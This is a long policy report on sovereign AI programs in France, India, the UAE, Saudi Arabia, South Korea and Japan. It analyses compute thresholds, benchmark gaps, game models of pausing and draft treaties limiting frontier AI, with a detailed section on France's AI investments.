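# Sovereign AI programs in France, India, the UAE, Saudi Arabia, South Korea and Japan, and where these states stand on limits to frontier AI

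## What are sovereign AI programs, and what would it mean to limit frontier AI?

A sovereign AI program is a state-backed effort to bring AI computing capacity, AI models or both under national control. France, India, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia, South Korea and Japan each run one. All six trail the United States and China, whose companies build the most capable systems. Writers on the subject call such states middle powers because they have influence in AI, but none can match either leader on its own. A separate debate concerns whether and how governments should restrain the most advanced models. It matters to these six states because a rule that limits today's most advanced models also limits anyone hoping to build the next ones.

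Chatham House, a London policy institute, defines sovereign AI broadly, as a country's ability to influence, develop and deploy AI in line with its national interests. Governments cite defence, growth or public services as reasons for wanting it, and many want models that handle their own languages well. Another common concern is the US CLOUD Act of 2018, which lets American authorities compel US-headquartered companies to hand over data they store abroad.

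According to Chatham House, only the United States and China seek to dominate the frontier itself. That description now fits South Korea less well, because its science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, announced in August 2026 that the government would put more chips and data into developing top-tier frontier models, as Kim (2026) reported in *AAII* for the Korean news site Edaily.

### Control by layer

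CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, starts from a common picture of AI as a stack of five layers. The bottom layer is energy, the electricity that data centres use. The second is chips, the specialised processors that do the calculations. The third is infrastructure, the data centres, networks and cloud services that put the chips to use. The fourth is models, the trained systems, and the fifth is applications, the products through which people use the models.

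A state can control one layer and rent the rest, which CSET calls "partial sovereignty". India has its own language models and publicly funded computing capacity, but its processors come from the American firms Nvidia and AMD, and American companies run much of its cloud. France has a serious model developer, Mistral AI, which is also building data centres with Nvidia as a partner. South Korea's lead strategist has called for "full-stack" sovereignty, in which no critical part depends on a foreign company or government. Chatham House thinks no country can achieve this, not even the United States or China, because the supply chains are too entangled.

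The phrase "sovereign AI" means little unless it refers to a specific layer. The layer also determines which rules would hurt a state. A ceiling on model size would affect a state that trains large models differently from one that rents data centres to foreign companies that train them.

### Frontier models and training compute

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model performs many different tasks competently, whereas a narrow system might only analyze X-rays. The definition is relative, so a model can stop being a frontier model when more capable ones are released.

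Regulators often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained it. Lawmakers have therefore reached for a substitute that they can count beforehand. Compute is the processing capacity that developers need to train and run models, and training compute is the total arithmetic that goes into making one. Its unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a computer. (FLOPS, with a capital S, usually means a speed: operations per second.)

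Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-2 at 2 × 10²¹ FLOP and that of GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵, ten thousand times as much. A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, five times GPT-4's total, has emerged as a standard trigger for extra scrutiny. A chip running constantly at 10¹⁵ operations a second would take about 3,200 years to reach that threshold, and ten thousand such chips would take 116 days.

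California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law, uses that figure to define frontier models. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) uses the same threshold to decide which states host a frontier developer. It treats France as a boundary case because outside estimates put Mistral's compute below the threshold.

A figure of 10²⁶ FLOP can serve as a compute threshold, above which developers take on duties such as reporting or testing, or as a cap, which no developer may exceed. Neither works well if compute stops tracking capability. Belfield assumes that larger training runs will keep producing better models, and he concedes that his proposals lose much of their force if better algorithms let developers achieve the same results with less compute.

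### The kinds of limit, from mild to severe

The mildest rules require transparency and incident reporting without making developers stop any work. Developers must publish how they manage risk, tell a regulator before starting a large training run, or report serious accidents.

Pre-deployment testing is more demanding. It means evaluating a model for dangerous abilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, before its release. Testing restrains a developer only to the extent that a bad result has consequences, and at present it usually has few. Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules of twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, and found that almost every evaluation body lacked the power to act on its findings. Outside the EU, none imposed a binding evaluation requirement on the companies that build models. A government can endorse this kind of testing while placing almost no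 burden on its own industry.

Licensing gives a regulator the power to refuse permission, and Belfield describes two points at which this could happen. The regulator could approve each very large training run in advance, as regulators already do for rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments. Or, if a trained model's test results looked bad, the regulator could require more tests or stronger safeguards before the model was released to the public.

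A cap on training compute removes the discretion because it applies to every developer, however good its safety record. A cap can also limit capability, which is harder to measure. A pause halts work on more advanced models for a fixed time or until some condition is met, while a ban has no end date. Most existing AI prohibitions are of a different kind and restrict how people use AI. In the sample of Schwab and colleagues, prohibitions address what a person does with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do. A law against using AI to fake intimate images, for example, does not limit the size or power of models.

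A frontier limit, in the strict sense, is a binding rule that restrains the development or release of the most capable models. This definition excludes reporting duties, and it includes testing only if a bad result can delay a release.

A limit's severity also looks different to a developer that is behind. Suppose the leading developer has trained a model with 10²⁷ FLOP and a follower has trained one with 10²⁵. A cap at 10²⁷ lets the follower scale up a hundredfold and catch up. A pause that holds each developer at its present scale keeps the hundredfold gap. Such a pause is a freeze, a rule that stops everyone where they are and so preserves the current rankings. A cap becomes a freeze only if policymakers set it according to where each party already is.

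Belfield sketches another design, in which states without a certified system for regulating frontier AI could not import the most advanced chips. This rule would burden importing states even if they never planned to train a record-breaking model.

Governments take positions on each of these measures separately. Belfield lists France, Japan and South Korea among the members of the international network of AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models. Membership is decent evidence that the three governments favour testing, but no evidence that they would accept a licence, let alone a cap. A government that rejects a cap may still favour testing.

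### How far the six states are from the frontier

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely quoted measure, combines tests of knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge into a single score. When the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 4.1.1 on 6 August, Claude Opus 5, from the American company Anthropic, ranked first with 63 points.

On 26 August the firm published scores for South Korean models. Motif 3, from the startup Motif Technologies, scored 47 and Upstage's Solar Pro 4 scored 42, while models from the conglomerates SK Telecom and LG scored 35 and 31. Kim does not name the version of the index, but the date suggests it was 4.1.1, which would put South Korea 16 points behind the leader.

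That announcement also sets a bound for the other five states. According to Kim, Motif 3 and Solar Pro 4 were the highest-scoring models from anywhere outside the United States and China. No French, Indian, Japanese, Emirati or Saudi model on the index that day can have stood above 42, so each of those states was at least 21 points behind. This is the only comparison that covers all six on one date, and it is a floor. Scores for individual models come from several versions:

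| State | Model | Score | Version or date | Distance from the top model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 4.1.1, August 2026 | none |
| China | Kimi K3 | 57 | 4.1, July 2026 | 3 points at the time |
| South Korea | Motif 3 | 47 | August 2026 | 16 points |
| UAE | K2-V2 | 14 | 4.1.1 | 49 points, for an older model |
| France | Mistral Large 4 | 26 | 5.0, November 2026 | at least 21 points in August, before this model |
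| India | Sarvam 105B | 18 | April 2026 | at least 21 points in August |
| Japan | no score found | | | at least 21 points in August, if ranked |
| Saudi Arabia | no score found | | | at least 21 points in August, if ranked |

The Chinese figure comes from Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026), which ranked Kimi K3 third in the world in mid-July, only three points behind first place. Claude Opus 5's score of 63 would widen the gap to about six points.

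The table probably understates the UAE's standing relative to the other countries, because it uses the score for K2-V2 and the UAE has a later model, K2 Think V2. Artificial Analysis' *K-EXAONE vs K2-V2* gives K2-V2 14 points and LG's earlier K-EXAONE 22, but leaves out K2 Think V2. LG's next version scored 31, so a single generation can add nine points. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) credited both South Korea and the UAE with "top-tier" models. Even so, the index supports that description much better for South Korea.

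France's score of 26 comes from Raschka (2026), who keeps a public gallery of model designs and warns against comparing scores across versions. Artificial Analysis replaced or revised nearly all the tests for version 5.0, so the gap between France's 26 and South Korea's 47 is meaningless. Mistral (2026) lists the French model at 1.05 trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, while Kim puts the Korean models at roughly 300 to 750 billion and the leading American ones at several trillion.

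India's score is the oldest in the table. Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026) notes that the startup Sarvam AI trained the model from scratch in India on government-provided compute. Sarvam's previous model, which scored 8, was adapted from a Mistral model.

The lower rows also call for caution because, as Raschka points out, version 5.0 consists mainly of English text tasks. If an Indian or Emirati team built a model to work well in Hindi or Arabic, that ability adds little to the model's score.

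Fewer sources estimate the gap in months. Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape* summarises a talk on the index in which the speaker put open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, roughly three to nine months behind proprietary ones. CSET counts nine Chinese models among the ten best open ones, so this range mostly describes China. For South Korea, the scores show only a minimum gap. Two companies already had models above 50 points in early June 2026, and Motif 3, released in July, did not reach that level, so it was at least a month behind and may have been much further behind.

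Other measures give a different order. Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 counts notable models instead of scoring them, and The Korea Times (2026) reports 50 for the United States, 30 for China and one for France, with South Korea in third place. The Global AI Index of 2024, which Chatham House uses, rates overall national capacity on 83 indicators. It ranked France 5th, South Korea 6th, India 10th, Japan 11th, Saudi Arabia 14th and the UAE 20th. South Korea's lead over France therefore applies to recent models and should not be read as a general ranking of the two countries.

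### Near in models, far in compute

A state can have a strong model and very little computing capacity. Kan, Wang and Patel (2026), in *Korea’s Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment*, estimate that Motif, a firm of fewer than thirty people, spent about $15 million on compute for Motif 3, experiments included. It had access to 768 of Nvidia's B200 chips. At the round speed in the earlier example, 768 chips would take about four years to perform 10²⁶ operations, and chips four times as fast would still take a year. The best model from outside the United States and China therefore very probably sits below the line at which California's law begins to apply. (It is also no longer part of the state's program: the Korean government dropped Motif from its national model competition in August.)

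Most larger-scale capacity is still only planned. CSET puts the United States' share of the world's AI compute at 75% and China's at 15%, which leaves 10% for all other countries. South Korea plans to build 8.4 gigawatts of data centres by 2029. Belfield projected in 2024 that the largest single training run of 2030 might need 5 gigawatts, so on paper South Korea is heading for frontier scale. But Kan and colleagues expect much of the capacity to go to Anthropic or OpenAI, and the country has no competitive AI processor of its own. In the UAE, Abu Dhabi is to host a one-gigawatt cluster for OpenAI, but the Emirati model in the table trails far behind.

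"Close to the frontier" can therefore mean two things, and a limit would affect them differently. Under a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, Motif could continue its present work, but a government that plans to use gigawatts of new data centres to train much larger models could not carry out its plan.

This report tests the claim that, among the states trailing the United States and China in AI, those closest to the frontier resist limits the most because a limit would keep them behind the leaders.

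## Why might states just behind the frontier resist limits, and why might they welcome them?

Near-frontier states might resist a freeze because they would lose the chance to catch up, while the leader would give up further progress but keep its position. A near-frontier state is one outside the United States and China with a serious program to build or host advanced AI. South Korea, which has the strongest models outside those two countries, has a better chance of catching up than Saudi Arabia, so it would lose more under a freeze. If governments reason this way, opposition to a freeze should grow as the gap narrows.

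What a state would lose by accepting limits also depends on how much catching up is worth. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its leading model, Fable 5, and customers in allied countries lost it along with everyone else. In *The Moonshot* (2026), Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace who writes on AI and middle powers, concluded from this episode that a state either owns a frontier system or is at the mercy of those who do, if two premises hold: the best systems bring a decisive economic and military advantage, and Washington can switch them off without considering its allies. He has doubts about both premises, but he thinks the evidence for them is growing.

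Leicht, in *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, adds that a country without frontier AI still suffers from it, because criminals anywhere can use it and the country's exporters must compete with foreign firms that have it. But he thinks middle powers cannot catch up in a free market, because good models help to build better ones and revenue buys more compute. This weakens the argument for resistance, since a state with almost no chance of catching up loses little by accepting limits, however valuable frontier AI would be to it. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club* also argues that catching up would probably cost too much for any one country, and proposes that middle powers share the cost. If that worked, they would have a better chance of catching up and therefore more reason to resist a freeze.

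India's objection to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 shows why a state just behind the frontier might resist limits on AI. The treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states only the five countries that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Other states that join must renounce the bomb. India had a nuclear program but had not yet tested a device. Indian governments called the division discriminatory, refused to sign, and carried out tests in 1974 and 1998. A freeze on AI would likewise write one year's ranking into law. However, Japan and West Germany, which had the industry to build a bomb, joined the treaty under American military protection. The treaty also offered members access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would negotiate disarmament.

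### Reasons to welcome a limit

A government that opposes a freeze because it wants to catch up could still support a cap at the leaders' present level, since the cap would leave followers room to grow.

Followers also bear risks that they cannot control. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that in an arms race humanity could lose control of AI, which would harm every country, however careful its own developers were. The race could also go well for the winner and badly for everyone else. At present no state rules over the others, but a state with a decisive lead in superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every domain) could place itself above them.

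A state that probably cannot win the race to superintelligence has a further reason to want an agreement before anyone wins. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) point out in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that the United States and China could agree now to share the benefits, whichever of them develops superintelligence first. Each would value a guaranteed 20% of future power and resources more than a 20% chance of getting all of it. Once one of them has superintelligence, it no longer has any reason to share. The same reasoning applies more strongly to a state with a 2% chance, although such a state has less to offer in exchange.

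### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented and serve only as an illustration. Suppose that a state values catching up with the leaders at 100 units, and that a freeze would spare it risks worth 15. It backs the freeze if

risk avoided > chance of catching up × value of catching up.

If catching up is worth 100 to a state and limits would avoid a loss of 15, the state resists limits when its chance of catching up is above 15% and agrees to them when it is below. By agreeing, it would give up an expected gain of 30 if its chance were 30%, but only 10 if its chance were 10%.

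A cap takes more calculation, because a follower may still catch up under it. Suppose the cap is set at the leaders' current level. The leaders can no longer advance, so the nearer state's chance of catching up doubles to 60% and the more distant state's doubles to 20%. Catching up is worth only 50, because nobody may go further. The value of the danger averted is also lower than under a freeze, say 10, because followers continue to build larger models.

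Suppose instead that the cap is set below the models both states already train. It averts the full 15, but neither state can catch up, and each must abandon work worth 8.

| Limit | Nearer state, which gives up 30 | More distant state, which gives up 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze | receives 15: resists | receives 15: agrees |
| Cap at the leaders' level | 10 + 60% × 50 = 40: agrees | 10 + 20% × 50 = 20: agrees |
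| Cap below both states' models | 15 − 8 = 7: resists | 15 − 8 = 7: resists |

With these numbers, being closer to the frontier changes a state's position only on a freeze. Both states welcome the high cap and reject the low one. Other numbers would change which limits each state welcomes, but a government's position would still depend on where the limit lies relative to its own models.

The example sets the value of avoiding the risk at 15, but governments disagree about how large the risk is. A government that sees little danger in advanced AI would put that value near zero and resist a freeze at almost any distance behind the frontier. The example also assumes that governments are indifferent to risk. A cautious government would value a 30% chance of 100 at less than 30, and might accept the freeze after all.

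### The temptation to let others stop

A follower might do best if the leaders stop and it keeps going. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models this temptation as a game between two states, a frontrunner and a laggard. Each either races toward superintelligence or pauses. Racing improves a state's odds of getting there first, but if a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance that it loses control of its system. Both states then suffer a loss, C, which the model expresses as a multiple of the value of a safe victory. Roussel and colleagues call it "Subversion" when the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races.

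If the frontrunner pauses, the laggard does best to pause as well only when

C ≥ W ÷ (1 − s) × (1 − e⁻ᴮ) × P − 1.

W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. The safety level of racing, s, is 0.85. B, the boost from racing, equals 1 − s divided by a measure of technological uncertainty. P is the frontrunner's chance of winning if both pause, and it rises with the gap between them.

In one of the settings that Roussel and colleagues plot, W is 1 and the uncertainty is 0.1. If the two states are equally capable, each has a 50% chance of winning, and the laggard pauses once C reaches about 1.6. That threshold rises to 3.6 when the frontrunner's chance is 88%, and passes 4 when it is above 99%. The further behind a laggard is, the more it must fear catastrophe before it will pause, which is the opposite of the claim being tested.

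This happens because in the model only the winner's system can cause the catastrophe. A distant laggard rarely wins, so racing adds little danger while multiplying its small chance of winning. The absolute gain is still very small. If the frontrunner has paused, racing raises a very distant laggard's chance from 0.7% to 2.9%, compared with 50% to 82% for an equal rival. Fear alone may not persuade the distant state to stop, but a modest payment probably would.

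If the frontrunner keeps racing, even an equal rival pauses only when C reaches about 8.9, so a follower has good reason not to pause until the leaders have visibly stopped.

The model is an unreliable guide to six middle powers because it has only two players, and Roussel and colleagues had superpowers in mind. They expect that pausing would be rational less often with more players. The paper is an unreviewed preprint, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

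### Where the draft treaties would bite

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025), a detailed draft treaty, would prohibit new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. That ceiling is a hundredth of the 10²⁶ FLOP at which California's law begins to apply. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted.

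A rough calculation shows what this would mean for a sovereign AI program. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, the fragment of text that a model processes as a unit. Active parameters are the ones that a model uses on any given token, which in many recent designs is a small share of the total. For a model with 49 billion active parameters and an assumed 15 trillion tokens of training text, the total is

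6 × 49 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 4.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Such a model would use more than four times the compute the ceiling allows, though far less than California's threshold. To comply, its developer would have to stop training after about 3.4 trillion tokens. The estimate leaves out experiments and later rounds of training, so the true total would be higher. Scher and colleagues know that models behind the frontier can exceed the ceiling. They put the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10²⁴. They chose a low ceiling because nobody knows at what scale the danger begins.

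The agreement would let people keep using existing AI. A leader could keep running a model it had trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, while a follower could not train one with even a twentieth of that compute. The leaders could not extend their lead by building larger models, but they would keep the advantage they already hold in trained models, even though Scher and colleagues list the end of the American technological lead among the drawbacks of their plan. A near-frontier state would be frozen behind the leaders and barred from training new models as large as those it already has.

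States behind the frontier might still hope to improve their models by finding more efficient training methods. Scher and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in three years would achieve what takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP today, slightly more than GPT-4's training compute. The agreement would also ban research into such methods to prevent this. The ban would badly hurt developers that work with little compute, such as South Korea's Motif.

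The rules on hardware reach further. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility, so every large national computing centre would have inspectors. Motif's 768 newer chips, at 10¹⁵ operations a second each, would pass the training ceiling in about 15 days.

States just behind the frontier might accept limits to gain the benefits of membership or avoid the penalties for staying out. The November draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would offer members security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and it mentions sanctions against states that refuse to join. A related text from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, would allow only members to carry out supervised AI work or own the relevant chips.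 MIRI argues that a coalition that controls advanced chips, chip factories and cloud services could deter holdouts. States that import their chips would feel this pressure most.

States just behind the frontier would have some bargaining power. Scher and colleagues think a pact between the United States and China alone would last perhaps a couple of years before the next closest country caught up, so the two leaders need the others to join. Yet the draft begins with a governing council of only those two, which may admit more members later. Its voting rules also create a permanent division into ranks, to which some governments may object.

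In September 2026, twenty-two political leaders endorsed a declaration that calls for mandatory testing but sets no compute ceiling, according to the Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

### How a limit ends

A follower loses less from a temporary freeze than from a permanent one. In the worked example, if the nearer state keeps half of its 30% chance when the freeze ends, its loss falls from 30 to 15 and it becomes indifferent to the freeze. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) recommends capping training compute for a fixed period while a new organisation works out the conditions for raising the cap. Any member could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances.

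Finke looked at earlier treaties on arms and the environment and found that none sets conditions for ending the whole treaty. They mostly regulate how a single dissatisfied member may leave. One of them, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, fixed the battleship tonnage of the great powers by ratio. Japan accepted a lower ratio than Britain and the United States, then renounced the treaty in 1934.

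Finke's withdrawal clause is bad for followers because it would let the leaders drop the cap when a state outside the agreement was about to benefit from it. In the case he considers typical, such a state starts far behind, acquires enough chips for a training run at the ceiling, and so draws roughly level with the leading members. Finke wants members to be able to leave in time to stay ahead. He recommends four months' notice because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long.

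Finke assumes that the agreement's members are China and the NATO countries. Of the six states in this report, only France belongs to NATO, so the other five would start outside the agreement. Finke expects members to press the rest to join, and a follower inside the agreement would be in a better position. Still, the argument that a high cap lets followers catch up works only if the leaders keep the cap after the followers have caught up.

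### A treaty led by middle powers

Scher and colleagues would start with the United States and China. Two AI safety organisations, Conjecture and ControlAI, instead propose that middle powers form a coalition first and then press the superpowers to join. Their agreement would take effect once its members accounted for at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. India, with more than a sixth of the world's people, would nearly meet the population threshold alone.

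Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and limit imports of AI services from them. Penalties would rise with the danger of an outsider's research, from tighter export controls to full economic isolation, and in extreme cases members could claim a right of self-defence. The hope is that each superpower would eventually join because membership would let it weaken its rival.

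*Modeling the Geopolitics of AI Development* gives the reasoning behind this plan. It argues that middle powers can neither win the race nor individually make a superpower stop. That leaves the "Vassal's Wager", in which a state allies with a superpower and hopes that it wins and then respects the state's sovereignty. The wager can succeed only if the superpower builds superintelligence first, keeps control of it and avoids a devastating war. If each of these had an independent 70% chance (again an invented figure), all three would happen about one time in three. Even then, the ally would have no recourse if the superpower broke its word.

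Allying with a superpower looks this bleak only if AI overwhelmingly determines who holds power. According to the analysis, the future is harder to predict if progress levels off before AI can automate its own development. An ally would then still have other things to bargain with. Chatham House views aligning with a superpower more favourably. It describes the UAE as "a valued partner, not a vassal state", because it traded capital and energy for access to American models and data centres. But it also warns that aligning is a bet that the superpower will remain willing to provide that access.

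In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht agrees with Conjecture and ControlAI that nothing smaller than their plan for a coalition of governments could halt AI development in the United States and China, but he concludes that the attempt is hopeless. He argues that the coalition's members would be politically dissimilar and have no way to back down, and that the first to defect would gain a large reward. Washington could, for instance, promise one member access to its best models while threatening another with tariffs. The plan's defenders suggest heavy penalties for defectors, but these would also make governments warier of joining.

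Leicht also thinks that asking middle powers to use their leverage for a global mission does harm. Their governments are short of money and increasingly focused on national interest, so advisers who ask this of them lose their trust. In the United States, the association with foreign regulation makes AI safety less popular. He would rather safety advocates helped these countries withstand misuse and economic disruption.

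He makes an exception for countries with a strong position in the semiconductor supply chain, which have real leverage over AI development. He thinks they might use it to try to stop AI if the next few years go badly enough, even if doing so would be ruinous for them.

Schwab and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They write that middle powers acting individually cannot draft treaties that bind frontier developers, but can build the practical systems that support such treaties. Muhammad Amir, in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, likewise doubts that states afraid of dependency will accept a pause on trust. He thinks middle powers should draft rules that benefit each party whatever its rivals do, such as requiring human control over lethal force.

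### What each view predicts

If a state's rank in AI drives its policy, the states with the best chance of catching up should object most to a freeze, and states further behind should sign more readily. South Korea should be the firmest opponent if rank is judged by models. Objectors should also soften when the proposed ceiling moves above their own models. A government that rejects both high and low ceilings must have some other motive.

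If shared risk matters more, states behind the frontier should press for limits on the leaders, however far behind they are, and disagree mainly about where to set those limits. Roussel and colleagues' two-player game, if extended to more states, suggests that those further behind will refuse to agree until someone compensates them.

The Vassal's Wager predicts that a closely allied state will follow its patron. The UAE would then oppose any limit Washington opposed, even if its own models were far behind the frontier, and would accept a cap if Washington did. Leicht expects most governments to avoid confronting the United States over a binding limit and to spend their money on access, adoption and domestic capacity. A serious attempt to stop AI would come only from desperate states with leverage over chips.

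A government's response to a specific ceiling or freeze would help show which of these views is right, but its signature on a testing pledge would not. It would matter whether the response changed with the level of the limit or with the position of the government's patron.

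## What has France built, and how does it reconcile building with regulating?

France is the only one of the six states that belongs to the European Union, so it has had to take positions on binding AI law while building an AI industry. It has one company that trains large models, plenty of nuclear electricity and a long list of promised data centres. Its president, Emmanuel Macron, spent years asking Europe for lighter AI rules, but in late 2026 he was calling for audits before release.

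### Mistral

The researchers Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded Mistral AI in Paris in 2023. GZERO Media put its value at $6 billion in February 2025. UNN's *Europe no longer wants to depend on the US and China* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that Mistral was worth €21 billion by December 2026 and expected at least €1 billion in revenue for the year. ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the most advanced chips, became Mistral's largest shareholder in September 2025 by investing €1.3 billion.

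Macron describes Mistral as one of the few companies in the world working on frontier models. He singled out France and Canada as the countries able to compete alongside the United States and China, according to *ШІ потрібно перевіряти, як іграшки* in the Ukrainian magazine Focus. His claim doesn't match the index scores, in which South Korea, which he left out, was ahead of France in August 2026. Mistral Large 4 came later, and few companies have trained a model of its size.

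Until 2025 Mistral only made models. In June of that year it announced Mistral Compute, a cloud platform running on Nvidia processors that was due to open in early 2026. Computer Weekly's *France is committed to AI, says president Macron* quotes Macron calling the project "our fight for sovereignty, for strategic autonomy". Kurir's *ŽELIM DA ŽIVIM U SVETU U KOJEM NE ZAVISIM NI OD KOGA* credits him with brokering the agreement between Mistral, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang and large French companies. Bloomberg's *Europe Seeks AI Independence to Avoid Tech ‘Colony’* (2025) describes the dinner he gave for Huang at the Élysée Palace to celebrate a deal for France's largest data centres. France's main attempt to control AI infrastructure therefore depends on an American company's chips. Macron said in December 2026 that Europe is "very, very dependent" on Nvidia, as trend's *Macron warnt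 Europäer vor Abhängigkeit von Nvidia* (2026) reports.

### Nuclear power and the €109 billion

Nuclear reactors generate about 70% of France's electricity, which suits data centres because they need large amounts of power around the clock and many of their owners have promised to cut emissions. Macron has made this the centre of his appeal to investors. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, he announced €109 billion of AI investment in France. GZERO Media reported a plan to dedicate up to 10 gigawatts of nuclear power to AI computing by 2030, roughly the output of ten reactors.

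Little of the €109 billion was French government money. Fortune (2025) noted that much of it would come from private sources, at a time when France had record public debt. The two largest pledges were foreign. The UAE pledged €30–50 billion for a data-centre campus, and the Canadian investment company Brookfield pledged €20 billion. Together they made up 46–64% of the total. In May 2025 the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX, the French public bank Bpifrance, Mistral and Nvidia announced plans to build the campus near Paris, with 1.4 gigawatts of capacity and operations starting in 2028.

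By June 2026 Macron had persuaded the Japanese group SoftBank to invest as much as €75 billion in French projects, according to Energy Connects' *Macron’s G7 Legacy Hangs on Fickle AI Funding and Data Centers* (2026). That pledge is more than two-thirds the size of the 2025 package.

It is much harder to find out what investors have built. In a post of 1 December 2026, which Enikos' *Μακρόν και Γέτεν κινητοποιούν οκτώ βιομηχανικούς κολοσσούς* (2026) reproduces, Macron wrote that data-centre projects had reserved 25 gigawatts in France, compared with 0.9 gigawatts installed at the end of 2025. Installed capacity was therefore less than 4% of reserved capacity, and it includes ordinary data centres not used for AI. A reservation also commits a developer to much less than a construction contract does. Macron did not say how much of the €109 billion had been spent so far. His figures are consistent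 with France being attractive to developers, but they are not evidence that it already has frontier-scale compute. The single cluster planned for OpenAI in Abu Dhabi would use more power than all the data centres operating in France at the end of 2025 combined.

The state's own computers are smaller still. Jean Zay, the public supercomputer near Paris that French researchers use for AI, gained 1,456 Nvidia H100 chips in its last major extension. If each chip performed about 10¹⁵ operations a second, they would need about 80 days to perform 10²⁵ operations, with no other users on the machine. Training runs often reach less than half of a chip's nominal speed, so six months is more likely.

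France also wants to host one of seven "gigafactories", very large computing centres that the EU put out to tender in July 2026. The smaller ones would each have the equivalent of at least 75,000 advanced processors. The EU expects the seven to receive about €10 billion of public money and €20 billion of private money, and the first to start operating in 2028. Income Magazine's *Pentru a rămâne în cursa inteligenței artificiale, Uniunea Europeană lansează o licitație* reports that the French government has promised to buy €100 million of computing from a gigafactory in France for public administration, research and hospitals. Others will own that capacity, and the EU has already arranged for the American companies AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to supply processors.

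### The December 2026 plans

Shortly before the Paris summit, Macron told CNN that Europe was not in the AI race (Ataman and Quest, *Europe ‘not in the AI race today,’ French President Macron says*). On 2 December 2026, at the Tech Creators Summit at the Élysée, he declared that Europe could win it. He hosted the summit with the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, for European leaders and eight companies: Airbus, ASML, BMW, Ericsson, Mistral, Nokia, SAP and Siemens.

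The plan most relevant to frontier AI came from Mistral and ASML, which agreed to develop European computing capacity for advanced models. Digi24's *Opt giganți industriali se aliază pentru a câștiga cursa AI* describes the aim as a European "hyperscaler", a cloud company big enough to offer what Amazon or Microsoft offers. Other companies at the meeting plan to design chips for cars, aircraft and robots. Those chips would do little for training large language models, which requires a different kind of chip.

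The French presidency estimated that the eight companies' projects could add as much as €150 billion a year to European GDP by 2030–2035. This estimate is hard to assess because Macron acknowledged that the projects had neither budgets nor timetables yet. A separate group of 80 companies presented about thirty projects together worth a little over €3 billion, according to Boursorama's *Huit géants industriels européens s'engagent sur des projets* (2026).

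The same day, France and six other states (Finland, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland) launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a non-profit research laboratory. Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026) puts the first phase at more than €1 billion. Private partners have committed €800 million over five years, including Schwarz Digits, the computing arm of a German retail group, and AMD, an American chip company. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* points out that this sum includes computing time and engineering help as well as money, and that the partners have not disclosed how much cash the laboratory will receive.

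The seven governments plan to contribute 100 million hours of GPU time a year for five years, on public machines. (A GPU is the kind of processor that does most AI calculation.) That equals about 11,400 processors running continuously. At 10¹⁵ operations a second each, they would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in ten days and California's threshold of 10²⁶ in a little over three months. EFAI could in principle train a very large model, but the hours will be spread over several countries' machines and many research teams, and a large training run needs thousands of processors in one place. The launch documents do not list the sites.

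EFAI's planned subjects include models that predict how a physical scene will change, new learning methods, and tools for science. Its founders consider this work too slow to pay off for private investors and too expensive for universities. The work may matter a great deal if today's methods stop improving. But EFAI is not meant to produce a rival to the leading chatbots, so it doesn't give France the frontier model that Macron says Europe needs. It also will not begin operating before the second quarter of 2027.

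| Project | What its backers have promised | Owner or source of money | Timetable |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data centres in France | 25 GW of power reserved | mostly private companies | 0.9 GW installed at the end of 2025 |
| Campus near Paris | 1.4 GW | MGX, Bpifrance, Mistral, Nvidia | first operations in 2028 |
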